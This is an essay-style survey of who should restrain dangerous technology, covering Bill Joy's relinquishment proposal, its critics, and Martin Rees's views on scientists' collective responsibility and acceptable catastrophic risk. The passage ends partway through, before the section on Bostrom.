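# Who should hold dangerous technology back: Bill Joy, Martin Rees and Nick Bostrom on scientists, scientific communities and states

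## The question: who is to do the restraining?

Some scientific discoveries could kill many people, through malice or accident. For example, a biologist may find out how to make an influenza virus both deadly and easy to catch. To prevent the harm, somebody has to stop the experiment, keep the result out of print, or stop readers from using it. Much of the debate on dangerous technology concerns who should be this agent of restraint, the person or body that holds a technology back. The candidates include the individual researcher, the scientific community with its journals and funding bodies, national governments, and an authority above governments.

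Between 2000 and 2019, the computer engineer Bill Joy, the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Nick Bostrom each wrote about who should hold dangerous technology back. All three feared that humanity might wreck its civilization with its own inventions, but each has become associated with a different answer, Joy with scientists, Rees with scientific communities and Bostrom with states.

Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems when *Wired* published his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in April 2000. His early software had grown into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and he later helped to design microprocessors. Joy (2000) traced his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of individuals, because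 they require knowledge but not large plants or rare materials. His remedy was "relinquishment", under which researchers would refuse the work and inspectors would check compliance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*, most industry leaders politely attributed the suggestion to "hysterical pessimism".

Martin Rees, a cosmologist at the University of Cambridge and Britain's Astronomer Royal, is associated with limits that the scientific community sets for itself. In 2003 he published *Our Final Century*, which appeared in the United States as *Our Final Hour* (New Statesman, 2014). In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision about the book, he gave civilization a 50 per cent chance of a setback within the century as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, though he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. In *A planet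 on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) expected that new technology would eventually let millions of people cause damage on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day, so that even one embittered loner could be too many.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in the journal *Global Policy* in November 2019. He asked what would follow if some future technology destroyed, by default, the civilization that invented it. He concluded that a general defence would require states that can monitor their citizens closely and a global authority that can compel states to cooperate. Bostrom left open whether such a technology exists, and he did not give an overall verdict on surveillance and global governance.

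### What to hold back, and who holds it back

Discussions of dangerous research often fail to separate what should be restrained from who should restrain it. The restraint could apply to a whole field, a single experiment, a publication, a machine, or only certain uses of the machine. Bostrom, for instance, would discourage research into laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make bomb material cheaper to produce. He would allow DNA synthesis but restrict the equipment, so that a few closely monitored companies sell synthesis as a service and nobody can simply buy a machine. Deciding what to restrain still leaves open who should do the discouraging and restricting.

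The history of nuclear weapons shows that people can largely agree on which work should stop but differ on who should stop it. After the Second World War the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, contributed to the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Under its plan, as Joy recounts, nations would have handed nuclear weapons work over to an international agency. Fifty years after Hiroshima Hans Bethe, another veteran of the bomb project, appealed instead to the conscience of each scientist, calling on all scientists to "cease and desist" from work on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

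The same agent can also have a choice of what to restrict. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The United States government might then ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, or it might try to rid the country of glass or batteries. The government does the restraining in either case, but a ban on physics would restrict university departments, while a ban on materials would restrict every household.

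The party doing the restraining can also change while the danger stays the same. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. In Bostrom's telling, Szilard first guarded the idea himself and tried to persuade fellow physicists not to publish on it. He would convince few of them without explaining the danger, but explaining it would spread the dangerous idea. He later wrote with Albert Einstein to President Roosevelt, and the government responded by building the bomb. When many of the project's scientists argued after the war for international control of atomic energy, their views carried little weight because they no longer controlled policy.

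"The scientific community" is a less definite agent than a person or a government. In *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, a chapter on how the way science is run affects threats to humanity's survival, Sundaram (2023) counts funders, universities, companies, professional bodies, individual scientists and governments among its members. She objects to the view that either the state regulates science from outside or scientists are left to themselves. Training, professional norms and laboratory culture also steer research, often long before any regulator hears of it. So when someone proposes that "scientists" should restrain a technology, it is worth asking which of these members would do what.

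### Dual use, moratorium and verification

A discovery is dual-use when it has both beneficial and destructive applications. Rees said in an interview with Vision that scientists cannot predict how others will apply their research, and that a society that avoids all the risk also gives up the benefit. Dual use comes in degrees. Joy thought that nuclear technology divided reasonably well into commercial and military parts, which allowed governments to keep the military research in national laboratories. He saw no such division in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which companies were developing for the market.

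A moratorium is an agreed pause in a kind of research, usually until its risks are better understood. The standard example is a 1974 letter in which the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked fellow scientists to "voluntarily defer" certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) until a conference could meet. As Sundaram stresses, nobody had yet been harmed, and the researchers thought direct harm a remote possibility. Supporters of a moratorium, unlike supporters of relinquishment, expect, or at least hope, to resume the research. Either a profession or a government can declare a moratorium.

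Verification means inspection and monitoring to establish that those who promised restraint are keeping their promise. Joy says it becomes more difficult the harder it is to tell forbidden activities from legitimate ones, which makes dual-use technology a problem. Nuclear tests are conspicuous and instruments detect radioactivity easily, but a freezer full of virus samples looks much the same whether its owner means to make a vaccine or a weapon. An inspector may therefore need to see laboratory notebooks, computer files and trade secrets, and Joy expected people to resist the loss of privacy. If an inspector reports a breach, someone else still has to punish it.

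### Four questions about coercion

Proposals for restraint differ most visibly in how much coercion they involve. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. It can be physical, acting on the body, as when a guard locks a cell, or volitional, acting on the will, as when a robber demands your money or your life. Governments can use both kinds against a laboratory, by sealing its doors or by threatening its director with prosecution.

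Philosophers disagree about what is central to coercion. *Coercion as enforcement* contrasts an older approach, which starts from the power to stop people from acting, with a newer one that counts any threat that puts pressure on the will. The difference matters for science, where much of the available pressure consists of lost grants and snubs from colleagues. Philosophers also disagree about whether coercion is wrong by definition. On some of the views Kiener describes, only an illegitimate threat coerces, while on others a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces just as a robber does. The neutral sense is more useful for comparing proposals because it lets us establish how coercive a measure is before deciding whether the danger justifies it.

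In the control of technology, coercion means restraining people without their consent, through monitoring, penalties or physical prevention. Monitoring is part of the definition because it helps make threats credible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes an influential analysis by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a threat coerces only if its target finds it credible. A researcher who is certain that nobody will ever check their work has little reason to fear even a long prison sentence.

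Four questions bring out how coercive any given proposal is:

- Whom does it bind?
- Do those people have to consent?
- How does anyone find out whether they comply?
- What happens to someone who refuses?

### One laboratory under four arrangements

Suppose a laboratory plans to alter an influenza virus to learn what would make it both virulent and transmissible, and someone asks it to drop the experiment. Rees recalls a similar real case in a conference paper on the Nautilus website. Researchers had shown that such a virus was surprisingly easy to make, and they came under pressure to redact some details of their publication. The worry was partly terrorism and partly that other laboratories might repeat the work with poorer containment and accidentally release the virus. That pressure concerned only what was published, since the experiment had already taken place, whereas the laboratory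 in our example is asked not to run the experiment at all. That request could take at least four forms.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Consent | How others check | What happens to a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pledge | The researchers who sign | Each person gives it and can withdraw it | Conscience, and colleagues who speak up | Little or nothing |
| Professional moratorium | By expectation, everyone in the field | The field agrees broadly; a dissenter may not | Referees, grant panels, conference talk | Loss of reputation, funding or publication |
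| National law | Everyone in the country | The law does not wait for it | Licences, staff checks, inspections | Closure, fines, prison |
| Global inspectorate | Laboratories everywhere, and their governments | Governments perhaps; laboratories no | International inspectors with a right of entry | Closure for the laboratory, sanctions or force against the state |

The personal pledge is the least coercive of these, and it binds only the people who sign it. If the head of a laboratory keeps her pledge, a colleague who signed nothing may still run the experiment. A pledge can still include some checking. Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct modelled on the Hippocratic oath and to report breaches even if doing so did them serious personal harm, so a signatory who broke the code would at least risk exposure.

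It is harder to say whether the moratorium involves coercion at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stipulates that mere disapproval does not count as coercion, so by its definition a researcher who loses only the good opinion of her peers has not been coerced. John Stuart Mill, whom the same entry discusses, used the term more broadly. He wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion" and thought that shutting people out of their livelihood could be as effective as imprisoning them. A virologist whom no funder will support and no journal will publish is in roughly that position. Whether the moratorium is coercive therefore depends largely on whether it relies on a letter of appeal or on the people who control funding and publication.

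Restraint by national law is clearly coercion. Philosophers have long treated the state's enforcement of law as one of the clearest cases, and some call imprisonment the paradigm. The law binds the virologist whether or not she agrees with it, and the state can begin checking before she has done anything wrong. Bostrom mentions background checks and the monitoring of personnel in some types of biological laboratory, along with licences to discourage amateurs from altering organisms at home. But a national law cannot bind a laboratory in another country, and Rees told Vision that enforcing such regulations worldwide would be very hard.

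A global inspectorate is meant to close that gap, but some of those it inspects may not have consented. If it rests on a treaty, governments have agreed to it but their laboratories have not. A stronger kind would also bind governments that never signed. Somebody must also decide what to do about a laboratory that refuses to admit inspectors, or a state that turns them back at the border. Penalties against states can stop a scheme from being adopted. The Acheson-Lilienthal proposal led to the Baruch Plan, which went to the United Nations in June 1946, but nations never adopted it. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who suggests that Bernard Baruch doomed the plan by insisting on sanctions, though Rhodes adds that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have rejected it anyway.

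An arrangement can be strict on one of the four questions and lenient on another. A country may forbid the influenza experiment under heavy penalties but employ nobody to look for it, while a funding body that asks only for a promise may visit the laboratory every month. A proposal can also combine arrangements. Joy, the earliest of the three writers, wanted both an oath for scientists and visits by inspectors.

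## Bill Joy: researchers refuse the work, and inspectors check

Joy appeals to the conscience of scientists late in his essay, after arguing that nothing milder would work. He ties the appeal to a system of inspection that would have extended to private companies and computer networks. Critics have often responded as if the essay contained little beyond the appeal.

### From self-replication to relinquishment

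Joy thought that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) shared a danger because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism or a molecular machine can keep multiplying after its maker has lost control of it. Joy knew a milder version of this problem from his work on computer networks, where runaway copying can at worst disable a machine or a network. He feared that in the physical world it would do physical damage.

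That damage would differ by field. In genetics, Joy worried about a "White Plague", named after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, creates and releases a contagious disease. For nanotechnology, he quoted Eric Drexler, a pioneer of the field, who warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could out-compete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could start the process. His case about robots was more speculative. He expected the computers of 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as those of 2000, and thought this might make intelligent robots possible. He saw only a small step from one such robot to a robot species that could replace humans.

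Joy used the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for the harm that individuals could do without large plants or rare materials. Self-replication makes it worse, because a small group can usually produce only a small amount of anything, but that may be enough if the product copies itself. Joy also thought that commerce would keep people quiet about the danger, since companies were developing the new technologies for profit and nobody profits from publicising what might go wrong.

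Joy then considered two ways of surviving without giving up any technology. One was to leave Earth and colonise the galaxy. He asked who would be responsible for the people left behind, presumably most of humanity, and suspected that the colonists would take their problems with them.

The other was to build shields. Joy recalled the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a defence against Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had been present at discussions of the plan, thought that local defences might let through only a few per cent of the missiles but that the idea of shielding the whole country was nonsense. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield, a sort of immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that it might develop the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere. He believed that shields against dangerous organisms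 and robots would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop.

Joy called relinquishment the only realistic alternative left, so his case for it depends on this rejection of shields. His argument against shields is rather thin. The missile example shows that one defence was impractical, and the autoimmune example shows that another might be dangerous, but for genetics and robotics he mostly asserts the conclusion. It is not obvious, for instance, that developing a vaccine is as dangerous as the disease. Joy later called for a large programme of biological defence.

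Joy defined relinquishment as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He accepted that this conflicts with a very old belief in the value of knowledge and open access to it. But he thought common sense required people to re-examine even that belief if unlimited research put everyone in danger of extinction. He also thought restraint had to come early. People can copy ideas freely, so nobody can recall them once they are out. The last step in proving the atomic bomb was large and difficult, but the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication might come suddenly.

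### Why Joy turned to researchers

Joy looks to researchers largely because of his reading of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer had feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. That fear ended when Germany surrendered in May 1945, and some of the physicists felt that perhaps the work should stop. According to Joy, Oppenheimer argued for continuing because the United Nations, which was about to be founded, should know about atomic weapons in advance. Joy found this a strange reason and thought it more likely that the project continued because of its momentum, with the first test almost ready.

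The physicists also accepted remarkable risks. Edward Teller had calculated early on that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and Teller says he later ruled it out entirely. Oppenheimer was still worried enough about the test to arrange for a possible evacuation of part of New Mexico. Joy quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who blamed the "technical arrogance" that overcomes people when they see what they can do with their minds. Dyson also thought the United States dropped the bomb because nobody had the courage or foresight to say no.

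Joy concluded that scientists must take personal responsibility before a project builds momentum. He thought the researchers of 2000 had less excuse than the physicists who built the atomic bomb, because they were driven by habit, commercial competition and the desire to know, rather than by war with an enemy who threatened civilization.

The same history also shows that a few doubters can do little. Some physicists questioned whether to continue, and some scientists suggested demonstrating the bomb instead of dropping it on a city, but neither group prevailed. A researcher's refusal may have more effect in a small field where nobody else can do the work than in a project as large as the Manhattan Project.

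Joy meant his oath as an answer to Hans Bethe's appeal to scientists, which covered inventing, improving and manufacturing weapons of mass destruction. He greatly extended that appeal by asking for the same vigilance from people working in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Somebody who improves a warhead knows that it is a weapon, but a geneticist looking for a treatment may have no idea that her results would help someone make one.

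Joy also applied the test to himself. He was then working to make software more reliable, and he believed that reliable software made the world safer. He wrote that if he came to believe the opposite, he would be "morally obligated to stop this work", and he could imagine that such a day might come. He had not stopped, and the test left that decision to him.

### Treaties and inspectors

In their reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) read Joy as suggesting that principled individuals should refuse to work on dangerous technologies. They find this weak compared with the threat he describes, and it would be if it were his whole proposal. But Joy's first example of successful relinquishment is a government decision.

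The United States gave up developing biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. Joy explained that these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but others could then copy them easily, and rogue states or terrorists might get them. The country would therefore be safer if it did not develop them. He saw the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 as turning this kind of decision into law. He hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons would come next and help build a habit of relinquishment, though he admitted the politics were difficult, since the US Senate had just rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests. He thought even a cut to 100 warheads worldwide would remove the threat of extinction.

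To extend this to the new technologies, Joy asked for a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but "on an unprecedented scale". The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the drafters of the 1972 convention gave it no inspectorate. His regime would have covered computer networks as well as physical facilities. He supposed that companies would need new forms of intellectual property protection, since they would be reluctant to open their files. He thought the inspection was necessary even though it would reduce privacy and freedom of action.

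Joy wrote that verifying compliance would "also require" the oath and the duty to report breaches. Combining an oath with inspection is practical because an inspector who visits for a day may not be able to tell a vaccine project from a weapons project, but the people who work there often can. The oath would give inspectors informants as well as give researchers a reason to refuse the work.

Joy left much of the scheme open. He did not say whether the inspectors would work for national governments, an international agency or somebody else, or what would happen to a company that turned them away. Most importantly, he did not say who would draw up the list of forbidden research, which inspectors would need before they could start work. He wrote only of "certain" technologies within the three fields.

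Joy also had doubts about government, the most obvious enforcer. In a footnote he cited David Forrest's argument about strict liability, the legal rule that makes developers pay for any harm they cause. No developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so liability could not replace regulation. That left only government regulation, which Joy called "not a comforting thought". He hoped instead that humanity might agree on what it wanted and therefore on what to give up. As a start, he proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the subject alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences. Those conferences had discussed arms control since 1957, but Joy thought they had begun about 15 years too late.

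### How much to give up

Ray Kurzweil had helped to bring these dangers to Joy's attention and often defended Joy's forecasts against sceptics, but he disagreed with Joy about how much to relinquish. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to create a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, and that people should relinquish some things. However, he rejected giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology.

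Kurzweil had several reasons for opposing a ban. Nanotechnology results from a trend towards smaller components in every branch of engineering, so nobody can cancel it as a single project. The benefits of nanotechnology and biotechnology are also hard to separate from their risks. Stopping all bioengineered treatments would mean telling millions of cancer patients that research on their disease was over. Competition makes the research an economic necessity for companies and countries. Finally, a ban would push the work underground, where the least responsible people, such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on deadly expertise.

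Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. His main example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that nanotechnologists should not build physical devices able to replicate in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicating devices that carry their own instructions. Under a design called the broadcast architecture, each device would instead have to get its instructions from a secure central server, and withholding them would stop the copying. Kurzweil acknowledged that this is impossible in biology, where he and Joy expected the earliest danger.

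Joy's text partly answers this. He never proposed to abandon all of genetics, and his phrase "certain kinds of knowledge" leaves room for a short list. But he gave no list, so Kurzweil could reasonably read him as condemning whole fields. Research moving underground is a harder problem for Joy. More inspectors would find more hidden laboratories, but they would have to be more intrusive and would still miss some.

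Joy and Kurzweil were closer on coercion than their argument about relinquishment suggests. Kurzweil also wanted regulatory oversight and computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement, and he expected that balancing privacy and protection would be difficult. They differed more clearly over defence. Kurzweil was somewhat reassured that computer viruses had caused damage worth less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He answered the objection that computer viruses do not kill people by saying that a lethal threat would provoke a much more vigorous response. However, that response could still come too late to prevent deaths in an epidemic, which cannot be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup.

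The philosopher Max More was much more hostile. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argued that relinquishment was unworkable and unethical. Six billion people would not agree to give up technologies that offered them wealth, medicine and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, so he saw no prospect of stopping every company and hidden group from working on something less conspicuous. If only some people complied, hateful people would keep the technologies that responsible people had given up. More thought coercive enforcement would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". He accepted some voluntary, fine-grained restraint, but wanted open societies to speed up their research so they could defend themselves.

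Joy's best answer is again the American renunciation of biological weapons. The United States acted alone and, on his account, became safer, because nobody can copy a weapon that the country never develops. This argument is stronger for weapons than for dual-use research. A country that gives up research on dangerous viruses may also lose its ability to make vaccines against them, which makes More's comparison with unilateral disarmament somewhat persuasive.

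More began his ethical objection by comparing Joy's reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because belief requires little sacrifice and disbelief risks eternal damnation. Relinquishment looks like a similarly good bet if it requires little sacrifice and greatly reduces the chance of extinction. More denied both conditions. He thought that global relinquishment had almost no chance of success, and that it would leave people dying of diseases that the new technologies might cure. He would not necessarily choose it even if it did improve the odds of survival, because he also valued knowledge and progress. Joy acknowledged the medical benefits, but he answered this kind of objection mainly by saying that there is a limit to our material needs, which does little to address the needs of people who require treatment.

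### The brakes that society already has

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, first replied to Joy within weeks of his essay. They thought he had left people out of his forecast. Brown and Duguid (2000) argued in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* that technology and society shape each other. Thomas Malthus had predicted that population growth would end in starvation, and H. G. Wells that technology would crush society. Brown and Duguid thought such warnings help to prevent what they predict because people act on them, and they considered Joy's essay a useful warning of the same kind.

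Brown and Duguid's main example was nuclear power. Their longer reply recounts that a physicist predicted in 1940 that uranium would soon heat and light ordinary homes. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had only around 100 because of technical problems, protests and regulation. Genetically modified food met similar resistance in the late 1990s. The company Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered maize, and then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize turned up in other crops.

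They also questioned whether self-replication would be as unstoppable as Joy feared. Anything that replicates depends on its environment. An invasive seaweed was spreading off the coasts of France and California because it had found a suitable habitat without predators, whereas artificial replicators would at first survive only in controlled conditions. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently loses its means of spreading, and people can organise against it through hygiene and public health measures. Laboratories are also less isolated than they appear, because researchers in the same field constantly watch each other.

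This is a good objection to forecasts that assume nobody will react to a new technology, but it is weaker against the cases that worried Joy most. StarLink was a commercial product, so customers could refuse it and the company had money to lose. A small group working in secret has no customers and may not care about its reputation. The checks on StarLink also took effect only after the maize had reached the food supply, and Joy warned that some mistakes might allow no second attempt. Brown and Duguid replied in effect that such mistakes were far less likely than he supposed, but part of their confidence has proved misplaced. They doubted, for example, that machines would learn or use language in any significant way for a long time.

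They also came closer to Joy than they recognised. They wanted radically new institutions to deal with new technologies, and a worldwide verification regime would be one. But their warning about civil liberties applies to such a regime too. Malthus's exaggerated forecast had helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century, and they feared that exaggerating the new threats would make civil liberties look like a luxury.

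### Whether anyone could check

In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis (2010) looked at how a government might put Joy's proposal into law, for artificial intelligence only. He thought a ban on AI would be impossible to verify. International institutions could not reliably verify a ban even on nuclear weapons, although building a bomb requires substantial infrastructure and there are relatively few ways to do it. AI research, he wrote, can take many routes, and someone could do it in a garage. If one country gave up AI on its own, rogue states would also have a greater incentive to develop it.

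The garage comparison is out of date for AI, since companies now train the leading systems in enormous data centres. It is more accurate for biology, where Joy and Kurzweil both expected small laboratories to become dangerous.

McGinnis also called the oath Joy's "principal idea" for carrying out relinquishment. This gets the proposal wrong, but his objections to the oath are good ones:

- Many scientists would not take it, because they would disagree with Joy's forecasts.
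- Governments would often forbid their scientists to honour it, since computing is important to national defence.
- Private industry would offer large rewards for breaking it.
- Scientists who sincerely wanted to comply would struggle to predict which discoveries would eventually make AI more powerful.

Inspection could help with scientists who refuse the oath or break it for money, which is one reason to have both. It would help much less with governments, because a government that wants the research for its army is unlikely to inspect it honestly. It would not help with scientists who sincerely cannot tell whether their work is dangerous. Joy himself worried that his software might be a tool for building the technology that would replace humanity, but he could not tell, and he went on working.

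McGinnis proposed that the government instead fund research on AI that would not harm people, with panels of experts choosing the projects. He admitted that this might fail. It also would not stop anyone who wanted to build something dangerous without a grant.

### Journals, defences and insurance

In an article quoted in Boing Boing's *Kurzweil and Joy on the 21st century* (2003), Kurzweil still rejected relinquishment as "completely ineffectual" because the technologies were advancing on hundreds of fronts. Two years later, however, he and Joy agreed that scientists should have held back a particular piece of information.

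Researchers had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918, and the US health department had put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called publishing the genome "extremely foolish". They considered it more dangerous than publishing the design of an atomic bomb, because making the virus would not require rare materials such as plutonium, and releasing it might kill tens of millions of people, whereas a bomb in a modern city might kill up to one million. The journal *Science* had made depositing the genome a condition of publishing the research, although its editors acknowledged the concern about terrorism.

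Supporters of publication argued that the work could help scientists around the world detect and resist future pandemics. Kurzweil and Joy thought most of this benefit was available without publishing the full genome. Researchers could publish a specific finding, such as a mutation that might help explain why the virus was so deadly, and share the sequence only with scientists who gave suitable security assurances. They wanted scientific organisations to reach international agreements limiting such publications, and left the proper roles of government and industry for further discussion. They conceded it was too late to withdraw this genome.

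The article is much narrower than Joy's 2000 essay. It concerns only one kind of publication and leaves researchers free to study the virus. This is close to the fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil had recommended. The article also gives scientific organisations a larger role. It calls for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against biological viruses, although Joy had earlier written that shields would arrive too late and be as dangerous as the threat.

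Joy still thought that defence was not enough. In his TED talk *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy (2006) said that society would have to limit individuals' access to "pandemic power". He said it would also need sensible defences, because no limit would stop every crazy person, but that attackers had the advantage because doing one bad thing is much easier than defending against all of them. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk* quotes a passage in which he added that more technology could not solve a problem with the management of technology.

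Later in 2006 Joy suggested managing dangerous technology through insurance instead of relying on regulation. KurzweilAI's *How much do we need to know?* (2006), a summary of his interview with *New Scientist*, quotes his proposal to "price catastrophe into the cost of doing business". Actuaries would estimate a project's risk, insurers would charge for it, and companies would withdraw the most dangerous projects because they cost too much. His venture-capital firm had also announced a $200 million initiative to fund work on biodefence.

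The insurance idea is hard to reconcile with Joy's footnote of 2000, in which he accepted that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere. An insurer could not cover it either. Joy could answer that the idea is meant to stop any project that nobody will insure. But that works only if a law makes insurance compulsory and someone checks that laboratories have it, because a person who intends to start an epidemic will not apply for a policy.

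## Martin Rees: the scientific community sets limits

Joy's proposals start with the individual researcher who refuses a job. Martin Rees was more interested in what scientists can do together, by warning the public, advising governments and agreeing not to do certain experiments. He shared much of Joy's fear but wanted to give up far less research. He also doubted that scientists could police themselves, and by 2022 he was arguing that states should give up some sovereignty to international bodies.

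### Error as well as terror

Rees feared accidents as much as attacks. *Scientists*, a South China Morning Post article about his 2003 book, quotes his warning that technology could ruin life's prospects "through malign intent, or just through misadventure". In *Dark Material*, a lecture in memory of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, Rees (2006) said that even one person would be able to cause massive disruption "through error or terror".

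A scientific profession can do a good deal to prevent error, but less to prevent terror. A virologist who worries about accidents may welcome her colleagues' advice on containment, while somebody who wants to start an epidemic will ignore it. Rees did not expect scientific education to make such people rare. He pointed to the Raelians and Heaven's Gate, two cults whose members claimed to be scientific, and warned that technical training can go together with fanaticism.

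In *Existential Risks*, a paper for a Vatican conference in May 2014, Rees considered who might use a disease as a weapon. He thought extremists with definite political aims were unlikely to do so, because they could not predict where the disease would spread. That would not deter someone who believed the planet was overpopulated. The worst case he could think of was a lethal virus that spreads easily between people and takes a long time to cause symptoms.

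He also thought modern societies would magnify a small harm. Air travel can carry an infection around the world within days, and supermarket shelves would empty within a couple of days if supply chains failed. Panic spreads even faster through social media. The damage therefore depends on both what an attacker or careless researcher does and how fragile these networks are.

In his 2003 article for Times Higher Education, Rees imagined millions of people who each have a finger on the button of a doomsday machine. One irrational act, or one mistake, would kill everyone. But he suspected that the world would never reach that point, just as a house of cards collapses before it gets very high. Long before then, smaller disasters might become so frequent that society "corrodes and regresses".

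### Rotblat's example

Rees's model of a responsible scientist is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Britain as a refugee and joined the Manhattan Project. As Rees tells it, Rotblat thought the bomb could be justified only as a way to keep Hitler from getting one first. He was disillusioned as early as March 1944, when he heard General Groves, the head of the project, say that its main purpose was to subdue the Russians. He was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once a German bomb was no longer a credible threat.

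His departure did not stop the bomb, and Rotblat became more influential later, when he began to organise other people. In 1955 he encouraged the philosopher Bertrand Russell to write a manifesto on the nuclear danger, and Einstein signed it a week before he died. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War when their governments had few formal channels for talking to each other. Rees credits these contacts with easing the way to the partial test ban treaty of 1963 and the later treaty limiting missile defences. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

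It is difficult to say how much Pugwash contributed to the treaties, and a memorial lecture is unlikely to give a sceptical estimate. Even by Rees's account, though, the scientists' role was to persuade governments, which imposed the limits themselves. Pugwash had no power over weapons laboratories in either country, but it gave politicians information and contacts that made it easier to reach an agreement.

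Rees thought scientists owed the public this sort of effort partly because they had helped to create the danger. He quoted Solly Zuckerman, for many years the British government's chief scientific adviser, who said that ideas for new weapons came from scientists and technicians "merely doing what they saw to be their job", not from the military. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, said that nearly every technical innovation in the arms race came from the United States and that the other side soon matched it. Rees concluded that politicians' decisions drove the arms race, but that the scientists who developed the weapons shared the blame.

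For research with no military purpose, Rees compared scientists with parents. We think less of parents who do not care what becomes of their grown-up children, even though they can no longer control them, and he thought scientists should likewise care what people do with their ideas. They should forgo experiments that are themselves risky or unethical, encourage harmless uses, resist dangerous ones as far as they can, and alert the public to hazards. In Carnegie Council's *On the Future* (2018), an interview about his book of that name, he added that scientists who see new risks emerging should inform politicians. Rotblat had also favoured a Hippocratic oath for scientists. Rees was not sure that it would have any substance, but thought scientists had the responsibility with or without an oath.

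Scientists often cannot predict where their research will lead. McGinnis raised this objection to Joy's oath, and it also applies to relying on scientists for warnings. Rees himself noted that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in the 1930s, and that the inventors of the laser did not expect surgeons to use it on eyes. If experts forecast this poorly, they will miss some dangers and raise some false alarms. The problem is less serious when the experiment itself is hazardous. A virologist who makes a virus more contagious can see that it could escape without predicting anyone's future behaviour.

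### A tiny risk on everyone's behalf

Rees discussed particle accelerators as a case in which the experiment itself might be dangerous, however unlikely that was. Physicists use these machines to smash atoms together at enormous energies. Some people asked whether such a collision might turn the Earth into hypothetical particles called strangelets, or set off a "phase transition" that would tear space apart. In the Vatican paper, Rees said the media had been right to press physicists on these questions.

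The physicists answered that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, collide in the galaxy at much higher energies than any accelerator can reach, and space has survived. Cosmic rays have also struck white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense, without converting them into strangelets. This is a good argument because it relies on what has already happened in nature rather than on a theory about untested conditions. But it only covers conditions that have occurred naturally, so Rees wanted physicists to be cautious about creating conditions that have no precedent in the cosmos.

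He then asked how small the risk would have to be. One proposal is to accept odds of ten million to one against a global disaster, because the chance that an asteroid will devastate the Earth within the next year is higher than that. Rees put the chance of such an impact within our lifetime at about one in 100,000, or roughly one in eight million a year over 80 years. The proposal would therefore let an experiment add about as much danger as we already face from asteroids in a year.

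Rees argued that even if people resign themselves to a natural risk they can do little about, they need not accept an avoidable one of the same size. Regulators already expect designers of nuclear power stations to show that the chance of a meltdown is below one in a million per year, and a meltdown would not destroy the planet. Rees thought the public might therefore reasonably demand odds of a billion to one, or even a trillion to one, against disaster before allowing an experiment that threatened everybody.

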